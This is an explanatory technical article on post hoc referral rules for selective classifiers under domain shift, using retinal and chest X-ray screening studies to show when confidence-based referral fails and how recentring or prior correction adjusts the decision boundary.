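# Post hoc referral rules for classifiers under domain shift, and how to evaluate them

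## Referral, confidence and domain shift: the background

In selective classification, a model answers only the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Researchers also call this selective prediction, abstention, or classification with a reject option. In medical screening, a typical application, the model produces a diagnosis and a confidence score for each image, then either issues the diagnosis or refers the image to a clinician. This assumes that the model errs more often when its confidence is low. The assumption usually holds for images resembling the training data, but it can fail for images from another country, hospital or camera. The model may then keep cases it gets wrong and refer cases it would have got right.

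Screening for diabetic retinopathy shows the problem. The disease damages the retina and can lead to blindness, and screening programmes look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on photographs from the United States and tested them on photographs from India, which came from different patients and different equipment. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher output than a random healthy one. AUROC was higher on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. But when they referred the images with the least confident predictions, AUROC on the remaining Indian images fell for most of the networks. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with their own network in *Rescuing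 referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*. Its AUROC was 0.91 on the more confident half of the Indian images and only 0.82 on the most confident 30%. In a clinic using this system, referring more images would have taken more of the specialists' time and left less reliable automated diagnoses for the remaining images.

### The selective classifier and its referral curve

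Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, give the standard definition. A selective classifier is a pair (h, g), where h is an ordinary classifier and g assigns each input x a confidence score. Given a referral cutoff t, the system returns the prediction h(x) if g(x) ≥ t and refers the case otherwise. Two quantities describe its behaviour:

coverage = P(g(x) ≥ t)

selective risk = E[ℓ(h(x), y) | g(x) ≥ t]

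Here y is the correct label and ℓ is a loss. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes selective risk the error rate among the answered cases. Suppose a system receives 1,000 photographs, answers 700 and gets 35 of those wrong. Its coverage is 0.7, its referral rate is 0.3 and its selective risk is 0.05.

Raising t lowers coverage, and plotting performance on the retained cases against the referral rate gives the referral curve. If more confident predictions are more often correct, accuracy rises as the model refers more cases. Referring cases at random would leave accuracy roughly flat, so a falling accuracy curve means the score ranks cases worse than chance. The curve depends only on the order in which g ranks the cases, so squaring a positive score or taking its logarithm changes the cutoff but not which cases are referred at a given referral rate.

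### Chow's rule and its condition

The theory goes back to Chow (1957), who designed an optimum system for recognising printed characters and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, sets out the simplified version now in use: a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a referral costs a fixed amount c. If p_max(x) is the probability of the most likely class, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p_max(x). Referring always costs c, so referring whenever p_max(x) < 1 − c minimises the expected cost. If a referral costs a tenth as much as an error, the model should answer only when its top probability is at least 0.9. The principle extends to other losses, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) states it generally: the best classifier abstains when the expected loss for a case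 exceeds the cost of rejection.

The best rule is much the same when, as in many clinics, the number of specialist appointments is fixed and there is no agreed penalty for an error. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) considers two classes with a cap on the abstention rate, and shows that the best rule refers the cases whose probability of being positive is closest to one half. The proof uses an exchange argument. If a rule answered some uncertain cases while referring an equal number of clearer ones, swapping the two groups would reduce errors without changing the referral rate.

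All of this requires the true probabilities, but a trained network supplies only estimates. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that the true probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are inaccurate, and proposed separate cutoffs for different classes. Bayesian methods have a similar limitation. In *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) point out that decisions are no longer guaranteed to be optimal when an approximation replaces the true Bayesian posterior, as it must in any large network.

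However, if the clinic fixes the referral rate, errors in the probabilities do harm only when they change the ranking of patients. A model that outputs 0.99 instead of 0.9, and 0.8 instead of 0.7, still refers the right patients first.

Such errors also occur without any change of hospital. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, examined five image and text datasets and found that abstaining more always raised average accuracy but could lower it for particular groups. One dataset concerned pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube and fail on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. If a new hospital received mostly untreated patients, the model would fail overall.

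### The baseline uncertainty measures

The simplest confidence score is the top softmax probability. A network with C classes produces C raw outputs, or logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one; the largest of these is the score. Two close relatives use the same probabilities. The margin is the gap between the largest and the second largest. Predictive entropy takes all of them into account:

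H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and is highest when the classes are equally likely, so the model refers the cases with the highest entropy first.

These scores come from one network with one set of weights. Other methods ask how much the prediction would change under different weights that fit the training data about equally well:

- Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training, which reduces overfitting. Leaving it on at prediction time and passing the same image through several times gives a spread of predictions. Band and colleagues used five passes.
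- Variational Bayesian networks. Here each weight has a probability distribution in place of a single value. The exact distribution given the training data is too hard to compute, so training selects the closest member of a simpler family, often independent Gaussians, and prediction draws samples from it.
- Deep ensembles. The developer trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predicted probabilities. The ensembles in the retinal study had three members.

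All three end in an average probability, and the entropy of that average is the total uncertainty. It splits into two parts:

H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + I(y; θ)

The expectation is over the weights θ. The first term on the right, aleatoric uncertainty, is the average entropy of the individual predictions and reflects ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred image. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is the mutual information between label and weights, which measures how much the sampled networks disagree. If two networks both give a patient a 0.5 chance of disease, the total is 0.69 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), all of it aleatoric. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the total is still 0.69, but only 0.33 is aleatoric and the remaining 0.37 is epistemic. Band and colleagues rank cases by the total because either kind may lead to a wrong answer. A single network with fixed weights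 has no epistemic term.

### Two classes, one ranking

With only two classes, most of these choices make no difference to who gets referred. A two-class network needs a single logit f, from which the probability of disease follows as p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The model predicts disease when f is positive and health when it is negative. The common scores then reduce to functions of the distance from zero:

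- The top probability is 1/(1 + e^(−|f|)), which rises with |f|.
- The margin is twice the top probability minus one, so it rises with |f| as well.
- The entropy has the derivative −f·p(1 − p) with respect to f. It therefore peaks at f = 0 and falls away equally on both sides.

Jones and colleagues use half the log-odds of the predicted class as their score, which is |f|/2. All four scores put the patients in the same order. To refer a share r of them, one finds the value L for which that share of logits lies in the band [−L, L] and refers everyone in it. The same holds for total entropy, as Srivastava and colleagues note, because it depends only on the averaged probability, which one can convert back into a logit. Dropout or an ensemble may move an individual patient into or out of the band, but the band stays symmetric around the decision boundary, whereas ranking by epistemic uncertainty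 alone would be a different rule.

Calibration, which adjusts predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies, often does not help here. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number T. This changes |f| to |f|/T and keeps patients in the same order. Rabanser points out that no increasing transformation of a confidence score can correct a ranking error. A transformation of the logit itself, however, can change the ranking. Platt scaling, an older calibration method, replaces f with af + b. If b is not zero, the band's centre moves to f = −b/a, and different patients fall inside it. With three or more classes, even temperature scaling can change how patients rank by top probability.

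A symmetric band makes sense only if zero is the point of greatest doubt. Suppose every logit comes out 2 units too high on photographs from a new camera. A patient whose correct logit is −2 has a 12% chance of disease, a fairly clear case, but the model outputs 0 and refers this patient first. Another patient, whose correct logit is −0.5, has a 38% chance of disease. The model outputs 1.5 and predicts disease with 82% confidence. That prediction is more likely wrong than right, but at moderate referral rates the patient is not referred. Srivastava and colleagues built a simulation with a similar mismatch. The old boundary passed close to the centre of one class in the shifted data, so highly typical members of that class were referred before ambiguous ones.

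### What can change between training and use

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct label stays the same. For instance, a new camera produces images with different colours and contrast, but the same lesions still indicate the same disease. A model that had learned the true probabilities for every possible image could still use Chow's rule. Real networks learn an approximation that is good for images like those they were trained on, and the new images may be different.

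Prevalence shift changes the share of each class. If diseased and healthy images each look the same as before, Bayes' rule implies that every correct logit moves by the same constant, the new log-odds of disease minus the old. Going from a training set with 50% disease to a population with 5% lowers the correct logits by 2.9, so an unadjusted model places its referral band 2.9 units too low. Changes of this size occur in the chest X-ray data of Srivastava and colleagues, where positive labels made up 46–59% of the training cases and 2–12% of the shifted ones.

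Inputs from unknown classes are a separate problem. A model trained to tell cars from boats has no correct label for a truck, and a retinal model may be given an image of an eye disease outside its label set. Changing the order of referral cannot make any of the available labels correct. The task is instead to detect that the input belongs to no known class. Cattelan and Silva warn that this task, calibration and selective classification generally do not align, so a score that works well for one may work poorly for another.

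Real deployments often combine these changes. The move from American to Indian photographs changed the patients, their other illnesses, the cameras, the image quality and the share of each disease grade together. Band and colleagues tested whether prevalence alone explained the failure by resampling the Indian images to match the American proportions of each grade. Referral improved slightly, but at high referral rates it was still much worse than on American images, so something about the images or the patients must also be responsible. Researchers commonly study such combined changes by training on one public collection and testing on the others. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does this with four chest X-ray collections, setting the decision thresholds on the source data and using the same thresholds on the other collections.

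### What a referral rule needs

Some methods for improving referral retrain the model, either to add an output that learns when to abstain or to discourage it from using features that distinguish the new site from the original, which requires unlabelled images from the new site. Anyone with only a single ordinary network would also need to do more training to use a variational network or an ensemble, and Monte Carlo dropout requires a network that was trained with dropout. Post hoc rules leave the weights alone and change only the score, the cutoff or the position of the boundary. Forgoing retraining loses less than one might expect. Cattelan and Silva cite 2023 work by Feng and colleagues on several leading training-based methods, which found that selection improved when the specially trained confidence output was discarded and the plain top probability was used instead.

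Post hoc rules differ in the data they require. Rules based on top probability, margin or entropy need no data from the new site. But with a cutoff set on in-domain data, they may refer far more or far fewer patients than intended, because the distribution of scores is different there.

A batch of unlabelled shifted images is enough to set a cutoff for a given referral rate. It is also enough for recentring, which subtracts a constant from the logits so that their mean matches the in-domain mean, and for split referral, which refers the same share of each predicted class. Vadera and colleagues use unlabelled data to train a second network that adjusts the predicted probabilities towards decisions with lower loss. Their objective also keeps the adjusted probabilities close to the original ones, so without labels it cannot directly detect that the original model is systematically wrong.

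With labels, a developer can measure errors directly. Cattelan and Silva tune their confidence scores on labelled hold-out data, sometimes no more than one image per class, and report that the gains persist under distribution shift, although they did not design the method for it. Guarantees have stricter data requirements. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses labelled calibration cases to choose a cutoff that keeps the error rate among answered cases below a set limit with high probability. The guarantee holds only for data like the calibration data, so a hospital in India that wants it needs labelled photographs of its own patients.

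## How to tell that referral is failing on new data

A hospital can find out whether a referral rule works on its own patients before relying on it, but someone has to label some of their images first. The check goes in this order:

1. Take a random sample of cases from the new site and have specialists label all of them, including those on which the model is confident.
2. Draw the sample's referral curves for accuracy and AUROC.
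3. Compare them with the in-domain curves, looking for a fall or for a missing rise.
4. If the curves look bad, plot the logits of the diseased and the healthy cases separately and see where the confident errors lie.

In routine work, specialists see only the cases the model refers, so a clinic that relies on their labels learns nothing about errors among the cases the model answers.

### The failure in the RETINA benchmark

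The most detailed evidence comes from the RETINA benchmark, in which Band and colleagues compared American and Indian retinal photographs. They used 35,126 photographs from EyePACS, the American collection, for training and 42,670 for in-domain testing. They also tested on 2,929 photographs from APTOS, the Indian collection, which are noisier, with blur and dim backgrounds. Medical experts had graded the photographs from 0 (no retinopathy) to 4 (the most advanced form), and the benchmark counts grade 2 and above as disease. For each method, Band and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from six random seeds. They chose the settings by AUROC on EyePACS alone, as a developer without Indian data would have to.

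The table gives average results in per cent. The deterministic network is an ordinary one with a single fixed set of weights.

| Network and test data | AUROC, no referral | AUROC, 50% referred | AUROC, 70% referred | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, EyePACS | 87.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 88.6 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| Deterministic, APTOS | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
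| Monte Carlo dropout, APTOS | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Deep ensemble, APTOS | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Mean-field variational, APTOS | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| Mean-field ensemble, APTOS | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 87.0 | 93.7 | 94.0 |

On EyePACS, referral worked as intended. Sending 70% of the photographs to specialists cut the error rate from 11.4% to 3.5%. On APTOS, the same amount of specialist work left the automated diagnoses on the remaining photographs no better than before, and the deterministic network's AUROC dropped to 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from chance. Accuracy moved much less, partly because AUROC also depends on which diseased and healthy cases are left to compare, so someone looking only at the accuracy curve might think referral was harmless.

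Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles started with a higher AUROC, but theirs also fell. Mean-field variational inference, which uses independent Gaussians, mostly kept its AUROC, as did its ensemble. But a developer would have had little reason to choose it from the EyePACS results, where the single mean-field network had the second-lowest AUROC of the twelve methods in the benchmark. The best method on EyePACS was an ensemble of dropout networks, and its AUROC on APTOS fell from 94.1% without referral to 62.3% at a 70% referral rate. Results also varied between runs of the same method. The deep ensemble's AUROC of 67.4% has an uncertainty of 7.3 points. A hospital therefore needs to test the particular network it will use.

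### Cheaper checks that miss it

A developer who checked only AUROC without referral would have been reassured, because all twelve methods scored higher on APTOS than on EyePACS. The British National Health Service standard for automated retinal screening, which calls for detecting at least 85% of diseased patients and clearing at least 80% of healthy ones, would not have revealed the problem either. Only the dropout networks met it on EyePACS, while nearly all the networks did on APTOS.

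Accuracy before referral is an equally poor guide to whether referral will work. In a second experiment, Band and colleagues trained networks on photographs showing at most moderate disease and tested them on severe cases. The deterministic network got only 74.4% of these right, far fewer than on APTOS. Yet referral raised its accuracy to 93.2% at a 50% referral rate and 98.6% at 70%.

Monitoring confidence requires no labels, but it can miss a domain shift. When Band and colleagues used predictive entropy to tell APTOS photographs from EyePACS ones, the deterministic network had an AUROC of 37.6%, worse than chance. The network was usually more confident on the unfamiliar APTOS images, so an alarm for falling confidence would not have gone off.

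Across the twelve methods, those that became more confident on APTOS also had the largest falls in AUROC under referral, with a rank correlation of about 0.94. The three whose AUROC held up, the two mean-field methods and another variational ensemble, were about equally confident on both collections. A rise in confidence on images from a new site is therefore a good reason to start labelling them, but not enough to conclude that referral is failing, because the pattern comes from one pair of datasets.

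Outlier detectors, which look for unusual images instead of low confidence, can also miss errors. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026), a study of skin photographs taken for remote diagnosis, reports that an unfamiliar but valid photograph can have ordinary internal features, so outlier scores miss it and the model still misclassifies it.

Calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, can also be low while a classifier is very confident in its wrong answers. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on CheXpert, a chest X-ray collection from Stanford, and tested them on another, MIMIC-CXR. For pneumothorax (air around the lung), one network had a calibration error of only 0.022 on the new X-rays, but its average confidence on wrong answers was 0.83. Temperature scaling fitted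 on CheXpert raised that confidence to 0.86. It had the same effect for both networks and both diseases in the study, while calibration error barely changed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling improved calibration under shift but did not improve selection.

### Reading the curve from a small sample

The number of labelled cases limits how small a drop in accuracy the check can detect. If specialists label 500 photographs, 150 remain at a 70% referral rate, and an accuracy of 85% measured on 150 cases has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points. That margin is much too wide to detect the deterministic network's drop from 86.2% to 85.4%, but narrow enough to distinguish 85.4% from the 96.5% on EyePACS. With a small sample, comparing the new curve with the in-domain curve is therefore more informative than looking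 at the shape of the new curve alone.

AUROC is unreliable when either class has few cases. Zhang and colleagues measured how much theirs could vary by recomputing it on thousands of random resamples of the test data. On 1,816 X-rays, one network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.836, with a 95% interval from 0.795 to 0.875. On a subset of 147 X-rays, only 20 of them positive, the interval ran from 0.627 to 0.888. Referral can make such an imbalance worse by removing most of one class. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), which covers 25 clinical conditions, found that AUROC fell sharply at extreme cutoffs, where the remaining classes were very unequal in size. It helps to write the number of diseased and healthy cases beside every point on the curve, and to ignore the far end if either number is small.

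A curve that falls steadily from low referral rates, or drops by tens of points, is a warning sign, but a slight dip at high referral rates is not alarming in itself. Once a model has referred its uncertain cases, it has to start referring ones it would have got right, and Band and colleagues attribute the late dips in their AUROC curves to this. The mean-field network's decline from 93.8% to 93.0% is an example.

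Each site also needs its own referral curve. When Band and colleagues pooled the two test sets, the deterministic network's area under the AUROC referral curve was 88.8%, almost the same as the 89.2% on EyePACS alone. On APTOS alone, it was 74.7%. The pooled figure barely reflected this drop because the Indian photographs in APTOS made up only 6% of the pool.

### Finding the confident errors

Srivastava and colleagues investigated the cause of the retinal failure, which some of them had already studied in a 2023 workshop paper, *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift*. On APTOS, their own ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.94 without referral, but the area under its AUROC referral curve was only 0.86. Referral therefore made the remaining cases harder to tell apart on average, mostly because AUROC dropped sharply at a referral rate of about 60%. On EyePACS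 the area was 0.91, above the AUROC of 0.87 without referral. Referral also failed on APTOS for a larger network pre-trained on unlabelled photographs from both countries, which had an AUROC of 0.95 without referral and an area of 0.82.

To see which errors were responsible, they sorted the predictions of the larger network, which here also used Monte Carlo dropout, into true and false positives and true and false negatives, and compared their entropies. On EyePACS, both kinds of error mostly had high entropy, so referral removed them early. On APTOS, this was still true of the false negatives, the diseased photographs that the network classified as healthy, but many of the false positives had low entropy.

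This happened because, on APTOS, the logits of the healthy photographs had a long tail reaching far above zero. The network classified some healthy photographs as diseased with more confidence than it had in any of its correct healthy diagnoses. As the referral band around zero widened, it took in the correctly classified healthy photographs, whose logits were only moderately negative. The false positives remained, along with diseased photographs that had similarly high logits, and AUROC then measured how well the logits separated these two groups. Srivastava and colleagues found nearly the same distributions with ResNet-50.

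The resampling by Band and colleagues had already shown that prevalence was not the whole explanation, and prevalence changes in the wrong direction. About 19% of the EyePACS photographs show disease by the benchmark's definition. The figure for APTOS is 41%, based on the class counts in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026). If only prevalence had changed, the correct logits would have been about 1.1 higher on APTOS, and the network would have been too reluctant to diagnose disease.

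On other data, the confident errors may instead be missed cases of disease. Band and colleagues plot uncertainty separately for each disease grade and for right and wrong predictions. In the experiment with severe cases, their deterministic and mean-field networks assigned low uncertainty to many photographs of serious disease that they had classified as healthy. These are the most dangerous errors in screening, because no specialist will look at the photographs. They also show that mean-field inference, which did well on APTOS, does not protect against every shift.

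### A simulated displacement

In the simulation by Srivastava and colleagues, the boundary learned from in-domain data passes near the centre of one shifted class. The simulation is simple enough to work out by hand. Each point has two features. The first separates the classes, with a mean of 0 for class A and 5 for class B. The second separates the domains, with a mean of 0 for in-domain data and 5 for shifted data. Both features have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.4. A logistic regression learns the boundary from 1,000 in-domain points per class.

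Because the features are correlated, the classifier does better in-domain if it uses both. The best possible logit for the in-domain classes is

f = 5.95x₁ − 2.38x₂ − 14.88

This puts the centre of class A at −14.9 and the centre of class B at +14.9. In the shifted data x₂ is 5 units higher, which lowers every logit by 11.9. The centre of A moves to −26.8 and the centre of B to +3.0. About 29% of class B now has a logit below zero, compared with 0.3% before.

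A referral band around zero therefore refers almost only class B cases. Referring 40% of all cases would mean referring about 80% of class B and almost none of class A. The classes are still as far apart as they were in-domain, and a boundary at −11.9 would separate them as well as the original boundary did there.

Referral fails less severely in the simulation than on the retinal photographs, where the errors lay further from the decision boundary. In the simulation, the classifier is mostly less confident on the points it misclassifies than on those it gets right, so accuracy on the retained cases still rises with referral, though it wastes specialists' time.

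### How referral deteriorates as the shift grows

APTOS is a single shift of fixed size. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues examined shifts of increasing size on satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026). For four datasets, they trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They then corrupted the test images with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity, and measured how much accuracy improved when the model deferred the 10% of images it was least confident about.

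The gain from deferral shrank towards zero as the corruption increased. It became slightly negative for one encoder under cloud and three under sensor noise, meaning that performance was slightly worse on the images left after deferring the least confident ones than on the full set. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that deferral cannot avoid errors the model makes confidently.

However, part of the decline occurs because referral can add less when accuracy is lower. Average accuracy was 84% on clean images, 34% under the third level of cloud and 15% under the fifth. Even a perfect ranking that deferred only errors could add just 9, 4 and 2 percentage points respectively. A gain near zero is therefore weaker evidence that referral is failing when accuracy is already very low.

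Their other measure, the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, is the amount by which the error rate, averaged over all referral rates, exceeds that of a perfect ranking. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 and 0.201 at the same two levels of cloud. If accuracy is a, a random ranking has an excess of −a ln a, or roughly 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28 here. The confidence ranking's excess was therefore roughly a quarter of a random ranking's on clean images, then half, then 70%. The ranking deteriorated gradually, and at the third level confidence still had some value.

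These corruptions are synthetic, and Lehmann and colleagues caution that they only approximate real changes in satellite data. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports the same trend, in which the accuracy curve drops further below its ideal as covariate shift increases.

### A displaced boundary or a ranking without information

A bad referral curve can have two quite different causes, and only one of them leaves a post hoc rule much to work with.

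The logits may still be in a sensible order when the boundary is in the wrong place. Suppose again that the camera makes every logit 2 units too high, and that the network outputs −2 for 600 patients, 2 for 100 and 4 for 300. The correct logits are −4, 0 and 2, so the network classifies 98%, 50% and 88% of these patients correctly. Accuracy without referral is 90%. If the clinic refers the 700 patients whose logits are closest to zero, it keeps only the last group, and accuracy falls to 88%. If it instead moves the boundary to 2, without changing the network or its logits, it refers the 100 patients with logits of 2 first, and accuracy on the other 900 is 95%.

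Alternatively, patients with high logits may be no more likely to have the disease than patients with low ones. Moving the boundary then only exchanges false positives for false negatives, or the reverse.

Although AUROC without referral did not warn of the failure, it helps to tell these apart because it doesn't change when a constant is added to every logit. It was above 90% on APTOS, so the model mostly ranked diseased photographs above healthy ones. Srivastava and colleagues also found that the observed frequency of disease there still rose with the predicted probability. Both findings suggest that much of the failure is repairable. However, moving the boundary can't fix the error when a healthy photograph has a higher logit than most diseased ones, because any boundary that classifies it as healthy would also classify most diseased photographs as healthy.

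In one of Mardhani's experiments, referring the most uncertain cases caught fewer of the classifier's missed cases than random referral would have. He trained a small classifier on APTOS, using features from RETFound, a large network pre-trained on retinal images, and tested it on DDR, another public collection. AUROC was 0.97 on APTOS and 0.58 on DDR, where the classifier missed 616 of 844 diseased cases. Referring the 20% of cases with the highest entropy left 519 of those missed cases unreferred, while referring the same number at random would have left about 493. Changing the decision threshold raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy cases, only from 56.9% to 57.5% at best, where chance is 50%.

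Sometimes referral fails only because of the uncertainty measure. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares several measures of epistemic uncertainty on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. With one measure, accuracy fell as the model rejected more images, while another performed well on the same shifted data. So it makes sense to draw the accuracy-rejection curve for every score the model can supply before giving up on the model.

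Ranking cases by variance instead of entropy was not enough for Mardhani's classifier and still left 478 missed cases. Training on local labels helped. A new classifier, trained on DDR with the same RETFound features, reached an AUROC of 0.86, and referring 20% of cases cut its missed cases from 129 to 72.

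## Recentring the logits and moving the decision boundary

When a new camera makes every logit too high or too low by about the same amount, subtracting a constant can repair referral. Recentring (mean matching) finds this constant without labels:

1. Run the model on held-out in-domain images and compute the mean logit, m_in. Training images are unsuitable, because the network has fitted them and its logits on them are more extreme.
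2. Run the model on a batch of unlabelled images from the new site and compute their mean logit, m_new.
3. Subtract the difference b = m_new − m_in from every logit at the new site.
4. Diagnose disease where f − b is positive, and refer the patients for whom |f − b| is smallest.

With dropout or an ensemble, f is the logit of the averaged probability.

Moving the decision boundary from 0 to b and leaving the logits unchanged gives the same result. A positive f − b means that f is above b, and |f − b| < L means that f lies between b − L and b + L. The boundary and the referral band have to move together. Suppose b is 2 and L is 1. If the developer moved only the band, patients with logits between 0 and 1 would get an automated diagnosis of disease, although their recentred logits lie between −2 and −1 and indicate no disease. The developer chooses the width of the band separately, based on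 the specialists' workload or an error limit.

The abstract of the workshop paper *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift* mentions several post hoc referral solutions but does not name them. Srivastava and colleagues attribute split referral to this paper. Split referral ranks cases separately within each predicted class. They do not test recentring, so the argument for it is arithmetic, which a small example can show.

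### What recentring changes

Recentring changes the diagnosis of patients whose logits lie between 0 and b. If b is positive, their diagnosis changes from diseased to healthy, so the model clears more healthy patients and misses more diseased ones. Accuracy rises only if most of the patients in this interval are healthy. Recentring also changes which patients are referred to specialists, because uncertainty is now highest at a logit of b.

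Subtracting a constant from every logit doesn't change AUROC when no patients are referred, so a developer can't use that AUROC to check whether recentring has worked. AUROC after referral can change, because recentring can change which patients are referred.

### A new camera and a rarer disease

Suppose that half the in-domain patients have the disease, and that the logits in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, averaging −2 for healthy patients and +2 for diseased ones. The model's in-domain probabilities are then exactly right. The overall mean logit is 0, accuracy is 84% and AUROC is 0.92.

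A new camera adds 1.5 to every logit. The class means become −0.5 and +3.5, and the model now classifies 40% of healthy patients as diseased. The overall mean is 1.5, so recentring subtracts 1.5 and restores the original logits.

With the old camera and a population in which only 10% of patients have the disease, the class means are still −2 and +2, but the overall mean is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.6. Nothing was wrong with the healthy patients' logits, so recentring introduces the fault it was meant to correct. It adds 1.6 to every logit, which moves the healthy mean to −0.4 and leaves 42% of healthy patients on the wrong side of the boundary.

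If both changes happen together, they nearly cancel in the mean logit, which is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 3.5 = −0.1. Recentring then adds only 0.1 to each logit and leaves the camera effect in place.

| New site | Class means before recentring | Accuracy, no referral, original | Accuracy, no referral, recentred | Accuracy, 50% referred, original | Accuracy, 50% referred, recentred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
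| No change | −2 and +2 | 84% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| Camera adds 1.5 | −0.5 and +3.5 | 78% | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| 10% prevalence | −2 and +2 | 84% | 62% | 96% | 69% |
| Both | −0.5 and +3.5 | 63% | 62% | 72% | 69% |

The last two rows have the same recentred results because recentring always sets the overall mean to 0. At 10% prevalence, this puts the healthy mean at −0.4, regardless of the camera's effect on the logits.

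In general, if the camera displaces both classes by d, the gap between the class means is Δ, and prevalence goes from π_in to π_new, then

b = d + (π_new − π_in)Δ

Recentring should remove only d, so the second term is an error. It is zero only if prevalence stays the same. With a gap of 4 between the class means, a change in prevalence of 5 percentage points misplaces the boundary by 0.2, which is also the standard error of the mean of 200 logits in the example. Using more images reduces the sampling error but not the error from prevalence. For the same change in prevalence, the error is larger for a better classifier, because its class means are further apart.

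The displacement must also be the same for both classes. If the camera raised the healthy logits by 3 and left the diseased ones unchanged, b would again be 1.5, but the class means would be only 1 apart instead of 4, and no constant could restore that separation.

The simulation by Srivastava and colleagues, in which the shift lowers every logit by 11.9, shows how much harm the error can do. If the two classes were equally common, recentring would add 11.9 and remove the displacement completely. If class A made up 90% of the shifted cases, recentring would add 23.8. Without recentring, 29% of class B would be on the wrong side of the boundary, but with it, 29% of the much larger class A would be, raising the overall error rate from 3% to 26%.

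### Correcting for prevalence

Prior correction is the standard remedy when prevalence is the only thing that has changed. In a two-class model it adds to every logit the constant that Bayes' rule gives for such a shift:

f_corrected = f + log(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − log(π_in / (1 − π_in))

Here π_in is the prevalence in the training data, after any oversampling of rare cases. When prevalence falls from 50% to 10%, the formula subtracts 2.2 from the logits, which moves the boundary to +2.2. Recentring moved it in the opposite direction, to −1.6.

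The corrected boundary raises accuracy without referral from 84% to 93%, but it detects only 46% of diseased patients, because accuracy depends mostly on the healthy majority when disease is rare. If missing a diseased patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best boundary returns to 0. Referral also reduces the number of missed diagnoses. Referring the half of patients whose corrected logits are closest to zero would send 95% of the diseased patients to specialists. Accuracy on the rest would be 99%, compared with 96% if the same share were referred using the uncorrected logits.

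With more classes, the same correction adds log(new class share / old class share) to each class's logit. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers Under Prior Shifts*, use this form when the future class shares are uncertain. They choose the adjustments on labelled validation data so that the model does as well as possible under the worst class shares within a set distance of an expected mix.

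A hospital often doesn't know the prevalence among its patients. The share of positive predictions is a poor estimate of it, and *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that this estimate is biased under some kinds of shift. In the example with 10% prevalence and the old camera, the model classifies 23% of patients as diseased, mostly because it wrongly flags 16% of the healthy ones.

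Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, compare two better estimates. The older one, the confusion-matrix method, uses the in-domain rates of correct and false positives to work back from the share of positive predictions:

π_new = (share predicted positive − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

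In the example this gives (0.227 − 0.159) / (0.841 − 0.159) = 0.10, the right answer. Their own method is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which works with the predicted probabilities themselves:

1. Start with the training prevalence as the estimate.
2. Correct every patient's probability of disease for the current estimate.
3. Take the average of the corrected probabilities as the new estimate.
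4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Saerens and colleagues tested EM and the confusion-matrix method on artificial data with 20 features and two classes. They trained small neural networks on 500 cases of each class and tested them on sets of 1,000 cases in which the share of one class ranged from 10% to 90%. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the confusion-matrix method estimated 18.1%. Correcting with the EM estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, while correcting with the true share raised it to 94.0%. They also used three medical datasets, with a class share of 50% in training and 20% in testing. There, EM raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer.

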